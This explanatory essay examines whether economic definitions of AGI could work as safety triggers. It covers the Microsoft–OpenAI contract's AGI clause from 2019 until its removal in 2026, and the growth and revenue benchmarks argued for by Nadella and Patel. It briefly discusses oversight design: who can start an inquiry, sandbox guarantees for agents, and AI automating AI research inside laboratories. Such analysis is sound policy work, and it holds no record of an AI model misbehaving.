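# Economic definitions of AGI as safety triggers

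## What economic definitions of AGI say and what a safety trigger needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad abilities at or above human level, but no single definition is generally accepted. Fletcher and Khan (2026) note in *Pathways to AGI* that every leading AI company promotes its own. Google's definition compares AI with people at "most cognitive tasks", while OpenAI's compares them at work that has economic value. Economic definitions of AGI are those based on work, money or growth.

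A trigger is a stated condition that, once met, obliges someone to take a stated action. In a safety trigger, the action is meant to prevent serious harm, such as tightening security around a model, having outsiders test it, or halting training. Economic definitions are appealing as triggers because firms and governments already count money and jobs. Whether they would work as safety triggers depends on exactly what people would count and how soon the results would be available.

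### The definition in OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI's Charter, a one-page statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The software developer Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, dates the Charter to April 2018 and finds its text unchanged since at least March 2019.

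The Charter's requirement of autonomy rules out a tool that needs a person at every step. "Outperform" means a system must do better than people, not just match them, but "most" means it could be very bad at some paid work and still qualify. The words "economically valuable" involve a judgement about which work matters. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) points out that a definition of this kind treats other work as less valuable, which is a choice of values and not a technical finding. The Charter's terms are also hard to measure, and it has no list of jobs, pass mark or examiner.

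OpenAI has not kept to one wording either. *The OpenAI Mission*, in which founders Brockman and Sutskever announced a new legal structure for the company, uses "automated systems" where the Charter has "highly autonomous systems". That is a lower bar, at least as worded, since plenty of automated machinery has little or no autonomy. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* leaves out economics and defines AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Anyone who ties an obligation to OpenAI's definition of AGI therefore has to specify which of these wordings applies.

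### Ability, impact and revenue

People use the word "economic" for three quantities that can change independently. The first is the ability to do paid work, meaning the jobs a system could do, whether or not anyone uses it for them. The second is realized economic impact, meaning measurable effects that have already happened, such as higher productivity, lower wages, lost jobs or faster growth. The third is one firm's revenue or profit. Strictly, this is a small part of realized impact, but it needs separate treatment because the firm sets its own prices and keeps its own accounts.

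Suppose a laboratory builds a model that could do most of what accountants do but doesn't release it. The model then earns no revenue and does none of that work in the economy. By contrast, a company could earn billions from a pleasant chatbot that can't do anyone's job.

Employment figures can mislead in a similar way. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, discussed this in a footnote to *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a report on when powerful AI might arrive. Cotra expected that automating a given share of the work people did in 2020 would reduce labour force participation by substantially less than that share, because new technology also creates new work. Machines have taken over most of the work people did in 1500, which was mainly farming. Cotra's understanding was that past waves of automation had little or no lasting effect on the fraction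 of people who are employable, so someone tracking only that fraction would have missed the mechanisation of agriculture.

A definition can include a sum of money and still measure ability. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar's test, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues class with the Charter's, requires an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million over several months. An examiner could run it once, in private, with no effect on the wider economy. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "Economic Turing Test", which Fletcher and Khan describe. An AI agent passes for a given job if an employer hires it without learning that it is an AI. Mann would call AI transformative once it can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. Although the judge is an employer in a real market, this test also measures what the agent can do, and AI could reach the threshold without having taken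 over half the jobs in the economy. Microsoft and OpenAI instead tied AGI in their contract to an economic outcome, about $100 billion in profits.

### From the employment test to economic growth

The idea of judging machines by the jobs they can do is older than OpenAI. In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". He proposed measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

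Nilsson then made a change that matters a good deal for triggers. According to a note to *What is AGI?* (2013), a survey of possible tests from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he decided it was enough to test "whether or not we have the capability to automate" the jobs, without waiting for employers to do so. Part of the reason was practical. Many present jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did, so a count of jobs actually automated would have to be compared with a changing list.

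MIRI preferred this test to the three others in its survey and suggested running it by scoring the machine on vocational exams for every job on a fixed list of economically important jobs. For a truck driver, these would be the written and driving exams for a US commercial licence. MIRI conceded that this is a little unfair, because probably no single human could pass a long list of such exams.

Nilsson also wrote, in a line that Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2022) quotes, that real human-level AI would mean that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated". The Charter's "most economically valuable work" is close to this, and both definitions are about ability. The natural reading of the Charter is that the systems must be able to do the work better than people, even if no employer has used them for it.

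A second line of thought defined advanced AI by its consequences. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced "transformative AI" as Open Philanthropy's term for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) explains that this term emphasizes the scale and speed of change, while "AGI" emphasizes versatility. Writers soon used the new term inconsistently. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) records that some used it for changes on the scale of electricity, others for something as drastic as the industrial revolution, and some implied that the AI of the day was already having a transformative effect. The paper therefore proposes three grades: narrowly transformative, transformative and radically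 transformative.

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra described transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Annual growth would rise from a little under 3% to about 32%. Cotra chose this definition because it avoids arguments about whether the AI is one program or many, or whether it has feelings. Filan objected that it also gives very little information about what the program looks like or does, and Cotra agreed. Her forecast used a more concrete concept, a "transformative model", which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains as a single trained model that would have an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution if many copies of it were running. Such a model could have gaps in its abilities, and Cotra thought it might be somewhat less capable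 overall than a person. The forecast, which centred on the 2050s, no longer looks plausible, as Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* observes, but the definition is still in use.

The full definition, which the AI forecaster Kokotajlo quotes in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, is software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, assuming people use it "everywhere that it would be economically profitable" to do so. That assumption makes this a definition by ability, even though it is worded in terms of growth. If a government banned the software, or firms were slow to buy it, growth might not change at all, but the software would still qualify. The definition is also stricter than the Charter's in one respect, because it takes cost into account. A system that drafts contracts better than any lawyer, at ten times a lawyer's fee, outperforms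 humans at that work, but few firms would find it profitable to use.

Restatements of Cotra's definition tend to drop the proviso. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* gives it as AI that "drives Gross World Product (GWP) to grow at ~20-30% per year". Read literally, that is a test of realized impact, and nobody could declare it met until statisticians had seen the growth. Both versions have the same name and are credited to Cotra, but as triggers they could fire years apart.

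### The parts of a trigger

A safety trigger needs a quantity, a level that the quantity must reach, a person or body to measure it, a person or body (possibly the same one) to declare that the level has been reached, and an action that follows. An economic definition of AGI supplies at most the quantity and the level.

The Charter itself has an example. OpenAI wrote that it feared a race in the late stages of AGI development, with no time for adequate safety precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It suggested "a better-than-even chance of success" within two years as a typical condition for this.

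The quantity here is the probability that a rival builds AGI within two years, the level is one half, and the action is to stop competing with the rival and help it. The Charter leaves out the two remaining parts, which are who estimates the probability and who announces that the condition holds. OpenAI promises only to work out specifics "in case-by-case agreements". Unless an agreement provided otherwise, OpenAI would judge both its competitor's odds and whether the competitor was safety-conscious enough to deserve the help.

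This pledge uses the Charter's definition of AGI, so it is a safety trigger built on an economic definition. Because it depends on a forecast of AGI, it can take effect before any system meets that definition. The drawback is that outsiders cannot audit a probability as they can financial accounts.

### Four tests

A safety trigger should fire early enough, rarely miss a real danger or fire without one, be hard to manipulate, and be open to outside checks.

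How early a trigger must fire depends on the action it is meant to prompt. Securing a model against theft does little good after the theft, and a halt to training has to come before the training ends. Any trigger has to fire before what Kokotajlo calls the point of no return, when people lose most of their power to make AI less dangerous. That point may well be a drawn-out period rather than a single day.

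A safety trigger needs to avoid both misses and false alarms, and chess illustrates false alarms, the less familiar problem. In 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring the world "within an ace" of machine ultra-intelligence. Machines passed the best human players in the late 1990s, yet in 2013 MIRI still thought AGI was several decades away. If anyone had tied emergency measures to Good's milestone, a chess program would have set them off. False alarms like that cost money and teach people to ignore the next alarm. A miss is worse, because the danger arrives before the trigger's threshold is reached and people take the lack of an alarm as a sign of safety.

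Manipulation becomes a concern when something valuable depends on the result. Fletcher and Khan, writing about the AGI threshold between Microsoft and OpenAI, argue that a threshold changes incentives even when the technology stays the same, and that it may reward delay, vagueness about capabilities and shifting definitions. A safety trigger invites the same behaviour, since the firm that would have to stop or slow down often holds the measurements.

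Outside checks partly remedy that. A regulator, an auditor or a rival should be able to establish whether the level has been reached without taking the developer's word for it. Outsiders can easily check published growth figures, but they can check an unreleased model's score only if the developer gives them access.

### From a trained model to a statistic

An ability shows up in economic data only after a series of steps, and each of the three quantities corresponds to a different point in that series.

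| Step | What happens | Quantity that one can first read here |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | The developer finishes a model that has the capability | Ability to do paid work, by testing |
| Used internally | The developer's own staff put the model to work | |
| Released | Customers can get access to it | |
| Adopted | People and firms pay for it and use it | The developer's revenue, and its profit once costs are known |
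| Work reorganised | Firms change jobs, processes and products around it | |
| Effects measured | Statisticians publish productivity, wages, jobs and growth | Realized impact on the economy |

A developer can take the first two steps without selling anything. OpenAI's *Built for Broad Benefit* says the company expects AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within the next few years. Such work can happen during those two steps, and it may shape every later model without appearing in sales figures.

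Adoption is uneven even after release. According to OpenAI's *AI for Human Agency*, the typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much of the models' "thinking power" as the typical user. OpenAI uses the term "capability overhang" for available abilities that most people do not yet use. Revenue reflects what customers pay for, so it can understate what the product can do.

Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) at the Anthropic Institute built an economic model that can be used to trace how an economy could move from the top of the table to the bottom. In the model, AI automates a growing share of cognitive work and displaced workers have to look for jobs in other occupations. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment, changes too small to distinguish from ordinary economic fluctuations. In its extreme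 scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year, which is still below the 20–30% in Open Philanthropy's restatement of transformative AI.

Cotra's original definition needs a similar calculation. Its proviso places it at the top of the table, with the trained model, but testing the model alone can't produce a growth rate. Someone has to estimate the growth that would follow if every firm that could profit from the software used it, and a trigger built on the definition would be only as reliable as that estimate.

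## How Microsoft and OpenAI wrote AGI into a contract and took it out

Microsoft and OpenAI faced a similar estimation problem in a contract. Between 2019 and 2026, declaring AGI had legal and financial consequences under their partnership, and from 2023 one test of AGI was how much profit OpenAI's systems could generate. This is the best-documented economic AGI trigger, although most of the evidence comes from press reports and company announcements, not the contracts. The trigger determined who could use and sell OpenAI's technology and how long Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue. None of the published terms required anyone to secure a model, test it or stop training it.

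| Version | Test for AGI | Who declared it | Who could dispute it | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | One system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Microsoft, by suing | Microsoft loses its rights to OpenAI's technology |
| 2023, "sufficient AGI" | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI | Microsoft, by suing | Microsoft loses its exclusive rights |
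| October 2025 | Unpublished | OpenAI | A panel of experts | Exclusivity, revenue payments and access to research methods end |
| February 2026 | As in October 2025 | OpenAI | The same panel | As in October 2025 |
| April 2026 | None | Nobody | Nobody | Payments and licence run to fixed dates |

### The 2019 contract

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want to reorganise itself around a product, so it chose to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The licence therefore needed an end point. Willison, who traced the AGI clause through OpenAI's announcements, says it would void Microsoft's commercial rights once OpenAI achieved AGI.

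The contract's definition of AGI stayed private for almost seven years, until it came out through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, who accused the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of abandoning their nonprofit purpose. The 36-page contract was an exhibit at the trial, and The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) gives the wording as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is the Charter's definition with "systems" changed to "a system". Read literally, the contract was stricter, because it required one system that could do all of this work, while a collection of specialised programs might together meet the Charter's definition.

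No court has settled that point. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late. The dispute was about OpenAI's purpose, not whether it had reached AGI.

OpenAI's board decided when the company had achieved AGI. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* explains that Microsoft could have lost access to the technology as soon as OpenAI declared AGI. Microsoft could sue if it thought the declaration was made in bad faith, which could have led to a long legal battle. Landymore, in *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that some Microsoft executives had always thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable". Microsoft signed because it was far behind in AI at the time.

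Microsoft may also have accepted the clause because it did not expect AGI soon. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* reports that in an email that came out at the trial, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI". If that view was common at Microsoft in 2019, its negotiators would have thought that giving up rights to AGI mattered little.

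### "Sufficient AGI"

Microsoft invested a further $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). When the companies renegotiated in 2023, they added a second test, "sufficient AGI". To meet it, OpenAI would have to develop systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits that it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The news site The Information described the test in December 2024 from documents that OpenAI had given to investors, and Willison reproduces the passage.

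The contract tested whether OpenAI's systems were capable of producing a specified dollar amount of profit, and OpenAI did not have to earn the money first. Landymore says this explicitly, and the wording in The Information's report supports that reading. Many accounts wrongly treat the test as requiring actual earnings. In The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, for example, the systems "need to generate" the returns, and the threshold might be many years away because OpenAI was making losses and expected no annual profit until 2029.

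If the contract required only the ability to earn $100 billion in profit, OpenAI could argue that it had reached AGI as soon as it had a model and a persuasive forecast. Having to earn the money first would have delayed that claim by years, because OpenAI could hardly have started accumulating profit before 2029.

Such a forecast is open to dispute because it depends on assumptions about the product's price, the number of customers, the cost of running the models and how competitors will behave. The published wording also doesn't specify the period over which the profits must be earned. Over 30 years, $100 billion is about $3.3 billion a year, which a successful company can make without a machine that outperforms people. Earning the same amount in two years would suggest something much more unusual.

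Reports also differ on how the new test fitted with the old one. In The Information's account, OpenAI would reach AGI "only when" its systems were able to make these profits, which would protect Microsoft against a declaration based on a lesser achievement. In Landymore's account, OpenAI could also declare "sufficient AGI", which would give it a second way out of Microsoft's exclusive rights.

### Where the $100 billion came from

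The sum came from the cap that OpenAI's financing placed on its early investors' returns. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, answered questions about this at the Musk trial. GeekWire reports that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, or about seven times the investment. According to California Insider, the contractual term for the $92 billion was the "target redemption amount". Landymore also puts the threshold for sufficient AGI at roughly $92 billion. The $100 billion may be the same figure rounded up, or may include what OpenAI owed other early investors.

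If Microsoft had invested half as much on the same terms, its maximum return would have been about $46 billion, and OpenAI could have reached "sufficient AGI" with systems roughly half as profitable.

The ceiling was also due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, on top of an adjustment for inflation, until Microsoft had received the full amount. Four such increases would take it from $92 billion to about $191 billion before inflation. It is unclear from public reports whether the AGI threshold would have risen too. A definition based on investors' maximum profits implies that it would. In that case, the standard for AGI would have doubled in about four years without any change in what machines could do.

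The number made sense in an investment contract. Once OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay investors everything they were due, Microsoft could give up exclusivity with less risk to the return it had negotiated. But the number had no basis as a measure of intelligence. Nor did it measure danger, because a model that could help someone build a biological weapon might earn very little.

### Who wanted the declaration early

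OpenAI had good reasons to declare AGI early, because a declaration of sufficient AGI would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and let OpenAI sell its products through other cloud companies. According to Wall Street Journal sources cited by Landymore, Altman believed in 2025 that the company was close to being able to declare AGI. OpenAI executives had discussed doing so with the release of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Programming is one occupation, so such an agent alone seems unlikely to have met a definition that refers to *most* economically valuable work.

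Microsoft wanted AGI to be declared late or never. On a podcast in February 2025, Nadella dismissed the idea of OpenAI or Microsoft announcing it: "Us self-claiming some AGI milestone, that's just nonsensical benchmark hacking." He may have been sincere, but this position also best protected Microsoft's access to the technology.

It isn't clear how much access Microsoft risked losing. According to The Decoder, a source told The Information that Microsoft would get whatever OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not anyone classed it as AGI. That is hard to reconcile with an immediate loss of access. If the source was right, an early declaration of AGI threatened Microsoft's exclusivity more than its access.

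Meanwhile, OpenAI was moving away from the idea that AGI would arrive at a definite moment. In March 2025 it wrote that it no longer expected a sudden leap and saw the first AGI as one step in a gradual progression towards more useful systems. In August, according to The Decoder, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term". This made the clause harder to apply. If ability grows continuously and nobody has set a threshold, when to declare AGI is largely a matter of choice, and the two companies had opposing financial interests in the date.

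OpenAI never made the declaration, but the clause still gave it something to trade. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to become a for-profit company, and Landymore reports that it stood to lose $20 billion in funding if the change fell through. Microsoft would not approve without access to OpenAI's technology after AGI.

### The expert panel

OpenAI announced the deal on October 28, 2025, in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft supported OpenAI's restructuring and would hold about 27% of the new company, worth about $135 billion. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the declaration.

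The companies also reduced what depended on the answer. Microsoft secured rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI. Three things could still end with AGI:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to the technology, and the exclusive position of its cloud service, Azure, in offering OpenAI's models to software developers.
- OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft, which would stop once the panel verified AGI.
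- Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would last until verification or through 2030, whichever came first. This category included models that OpenAI meant only for research or for use inside the company.

The panel was an improvement on leaving the decision to OpenAI's board alone, since OpenAI stood to gain from the result. But the companies did not say who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would apply, as The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out. The published terms also gave neither the panel nor Microsoft a way to start a review, so the panel would have had nothing to verify if OpenAI had built AGI without declaring it.

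It is also unclear what happened to the $100 billion threshold. According to GeekWire, the restructuring removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, so there was no longer a maximum profit from which to calculate it. The companies did not publish the definition. They may have kept the old figure as a fixed sum, gone back to the 2019 wording or written something new.

Four months later, on February 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same. They issued the statement to reassure people that OpenAI's new funding, announced that day, had not changed the partnership.

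### Amazon's redacted milestone

The largest investor in that funding round was Amazon, and its agreement may contain an AGI trigger of its own. Amazon committed up to $50 billion, of which $15 billion was due by the end of March 2026 and the other $35 billion depended on later events. GeekWire found two events in Amazon's regulatory filings that would oblige Amazon to pay. They are a move by OpenAI to sell shares to the public and a "Mandatory Funding Event", after which Amazon has five business days to buy the remaining shares. Amazon redacted the definition of a Mandatory Funding Event.

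The Verge and others speculated that the hidden milestone was AGI. The public part of the filing doesn't confirm this, and Altman's comments at the time suggest otherwise. He told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." That isn't quite a denial, because the suspected clause would start a payment at AGI, not stop a deal. Still, the milestone could just as well be a revenue figure, a technical target or something else.

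If it is AGI, OpenAI would again benefit from declaring AGI early, this time by receiving $35 billion, and Amazon would have reason to examine the claim closely. Amazon may also buy the shares at any time, and a public offering would require it to buy them whatever OpenAI's models could do. The commitment lapses at the end of 2028, or earlier if a related collaboration agreement between the companies terminates.

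### Fixed dates

On April 27, 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the AGI trigger in their contract with fixed dates. Under the amendment (OpenAI, 2026), Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft no longer pays a revenue share to OpenAI, and OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud provider.

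The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel. Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*, takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that both are gone. She notes that OpenAI may now never have to announce that it has reached AGI. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) also conclude that the clause is gone. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later confirmed that AGI no longer had contractual force.

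OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. GeekWire notes that The Information put the cap on these payments at $38 billion, which OpenAI would reach after $190 billion in revenue at that rate. OpenAI therefore knows the most it could owe, which it couldn't know while the payments depended on a panel's verdict about AGI.

Each company gave up something it might have won in a dispute. OpenAI could no longer end the payments early by declaring AGI. In return it got the cap and the freedom to sell through Amazon and others, at a time when it was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Microsoft lost its exclusivity, but a declaration of AGI could no longer interrupt the payments it received or its licence. As a major shareholder, it also had less reason to fight over revenue share, because money that OpenAI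 keeps adds to the value of Microsoft's stake. The companies said they wanted flexibility and certainty. Their financial motives are inferred from the terms, but they fit what both companies had been asking for.

### Why a safety trigger would need a different design

The clause's side provisions were its closest link to safety. Until October 2025 it reportedly barred Microsoft from developing AGI on its own, which limited the number of companies trying to build it. The October terms replaced that ban with a limit on the computing power Microsoft could use if it built AGI with OpenAI's technology before AGI was declared, although the limit was far above what leading models then required. The same terms gave Microsoft rights to post-AGI models "with appropriate safety guardrails", but did not specify any. These provisions affected who could build or use advanced AI, but none of them set out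 how to make a dangerous model safer.

Nobody ever declared AGI under the contract, so its history can't show whether an economic trigger would fire before a danger appears. The history is more useful for deciding who should control such a trigger. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, so the contract had to guard against a premature claim, and a panel that checks OpenAI's declarations does that reasonably well. Under a safety trigger, declaring AGI would oblige the developer to slow down or spend money, so the developer would be more likely to withhold a declaration than to make one too early. A panel that can act only after the developer declares AGI gives no protection against that. Someone outside the company would need the power to start an inquiry and obtain the evidence for it.

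Under the contract, OpenAI also had a well-funded opponent in Microsoft, which had lawyers, money at stake and a right to sue. Most of the people a dangerous model might hurt have no contract with its developer, so a regulator or some other body would have to take Microsoft's place.

Mistakes about timing also matter less in a commercial dispute than in a safety trigger. If a court had decided in 2028 that OpenAI reached AGI in 2026, it could have ordered one company to repay the other. But if a safety trigger takes effect too late and an unsecured model is stolen, repayment can't undo the theft.

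Regulators should worry most about how easily Microsoft and OpenAI removed the trigger. The companies rewrote it in October 2025 and dropped it six months later, at a time when OpenAI's leaders thought AGI was near. They were entitled to do this because the clause dealt with their own property and money. But if a safety trigger exists only in an agreement between companies that stand to lose from it, they can remove it the same way, just before it is needed.

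### Brockman and the "AGI era"

On September 3, 2026, a little over four months after the amendment, OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra. At a press briefing beforehand, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Frederic Lardinois reported these remarks in The New Stack, and Siegler (2026) quotes them in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

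Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel, and Microsoft's revenue share would have depended on the verdict. Brockman probably wouldn't have spoken so loosely then, and Microsoft probably would have objected if he had. By September he could describe Astra as he liked, and Siegler thinks OpenAI was using AGI as a marketing term. The remarks are weak evidence that Astra met any particular definition of AGI, since Brockman offered none and OpenAI had no panel to satisfy.

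When Astra launched, Aidan Clark of OpenAI told reporters that it was the company's first release for which earlier models had played a significant role in supervising the training. Siegler argues that if that kind of work accelerates, it will matter far more than a declaration of AGI.

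## The case for judging AI by its economic results

If AGI has become a marketing term, as Siegler thinks, one response is to ignore what developers call their models and watch what the models do to the economy. Nadella, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued along these lines. They disagree about why AI's economic effects have been modest, and none of them set out to design a safety trigger, but their arguments are a good starting point for defending an economic one.

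### Nadella's benchmark

In *Satya Nadella*, a February 2025 podcast interview, Patel asked what Microsoft would do if its AI revenue, then $13 billion a year, grew tenfold in four years. Nadella replied that the first thing to look for was GDP growth. He dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "benchmark hacking" and said, "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%."

Nadella reasoned that people who compare AI to the Industrial Revolution should expect comparable economic growth. He also thought the biggest winners would be the industries that use AI, not the technology companies that sell it. A growth benchmark counts those gains, whereas the $100 billion test in OpenAI's contract counted only the seller's profits. A growth benchmark also avoids arguments about which jobs to include, because growth figures cover new work as well as old. Nadella said that cognitive labour "is not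 a static thing", because once agents sort his email, supervising them becomes new work.

An economy growing at rate *g* doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years. At 10% that is about 7.3 years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. Nadella mentioned lower figures in the same answer, and the differences compound over time.

| Annual growth | Years to double | Size after 25 years | Where the figure comes from |
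|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 | 2.1 times today's | Roughly the recent pace of world growth |
| 5% | 14 | 3.4 times | Nadella, for developed countries |
| 7% | 10 | 5.4 times | Nadella |
| 10% | 7 | 10.8 times | Nadella, for the world |
| 32% | 2.5 | About 1,000 times | Cotra's definition of transformative AI |

Patel put the world economy at roughly $100 trillion, so 10% growth would add $10 trillion in the first year, about $7 trillion more than 3% growth. The benchmark has to mean growth after inflation, since rising prices alone could otherwise produce 10%. It is also much higher than Nadella's comparison suggests, as *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, puts average annual growth during the Industrial Revolution below 3%.

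A trigger set at 10% annual world growth would rarely give a false alarm, because it is hard to see what besides advanced AI could cause such growth. The same rate in a single country would be weaker evidence, since China grew at close to 10% a year for about three decades without help from advanced AI. The bigger worry is that the trigger would fire late, because firms everywhere would already depend on AI by the time world output had grown by 10% in one year.

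Nadella wasn't relying on the benchmark for safety. Patel asked him why Microsoft was spending $80 billion and not $800 billion if such growth was possible. Nadella answered that supply and demand have to match eventually, and that he watches the revenue from customers' use of AI as a check on how much to build. An investor can wait for that kind of evidence. When Patel asked what assurance he would want before letting AI agents run a large company, Nadella did not mention growth. He talked about conditions on what a system is able and permitted to do. He suggested that giving AI a physical body might be one threshold, and said people may want guarantees that an agent stays inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment.

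### Patel on missing revenue

Patel (2025) argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that low revenue shows what AI can't do. Outside programming, firms were getting little value from AI. People often explained this by saying that new technology takes a long time to spread, which Patel called "cope for missing capabilities".

Patel starts from the fact that companies easily absorb new workers. He borrows the writer Steven Byrnes's example of skilled, enterprising immigrants, who fit into a new economy almost at once. An AI as capable as those workers should be even easier to take on, because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes and pick up what other copies had already learned there. Hiring people is risky because employers struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, but a firm that has vetted one copy of a model can start as many more as it likes. Knowledge workers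 earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so firms would pay trillions for AI that could replace them. Firms were paying far less than that, so Patel concluded that no such AI existed yet.

He put the shortfall at four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, which looks too high. By his own figure, Microsoft's AI revenue alone had been $13 billion ten months earlier, and tens of trillions is at most a few thousand times that. But even a thousandfold gap is hard to explain by slow purchasing departments alone.

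The inference also requires that developers have released their best models and that the law lets firms use them. It depends on competition too, because if several laboratories sold a model as good as an office worker, the price could fall towards the cost of running it, far below the worker's wage.

Patel thought the main missing ability was learning on the job. He described a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and developers could easily train a model to solve it. Patel thought this missed why human workers are valuable. Nobody has to build a training process to teach them each small task in each laboratory, and most jobs consist of many such tasks, which change from day to day.

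He also used revenue to check his own definitions. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It hadn't done so, and he took the lack of trillions in revenue as a sign that his old definition of AGI had been too narrow. In the 2025 essay, he defined AGI as something like the ability to fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He wrote that models were becoming more impressive as fast as the optimists predicted, "but more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict".

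Revenue could track ability closely and still be a poor safety signal if a developer could get from ordinary models to dangerous ones without selling much in between. Patel (2025) had reasons to doubt that this would happen. He argued in June that an AI able to learn on the job might become superintelligent (better than people at practically everything) by doing every job in the economy and pooling what its copies learned. In December he called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Millions of customers would be paying for the models while this happened, so revenue should rise along with the danger.

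The alternative was that laboratories would automate AI research first and let the automated researchers work out the rest. Patel found this "super implausible", because a researcher without the basic learning abilities of a child would have to solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century.

### Patel's change of mind

Patel had abandoned that last argument within a year. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on November 13, Patel (2026) expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

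Progress in mathematics did much to persuade Patel. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In autumn 2026, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel accepts that the models did this without being able to ask powerful questions or open up new fields. That is a serious limitation in mathematics, where the aim is to understand, but AI laboratories mainly want to know whether a change makes training more efficient or a model smarter, and they can measure both. A system that is persistent, has broad knowledge and is good at well-defined problems could therefore achieve a great deal in AI research without learning the way people do.

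Patel also cites evidence from inside the laboratories:

- METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three months at Anthropic. It concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to its use of AI.
- Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.
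- At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most went from about $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August.

All three concern internal deployment, a developer's use of its own models, which hardly shows in sales figures or GDP.

Patel still interprets revenue the same way after the change. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, released eleven days later, Patel (2026) maintains that AI is worse than people at almost everything. He says of OpenAI's GPT-6, "It can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor." He puts information technology at 1% of the economy, and well-defined coding tasks at a small fraction of that.

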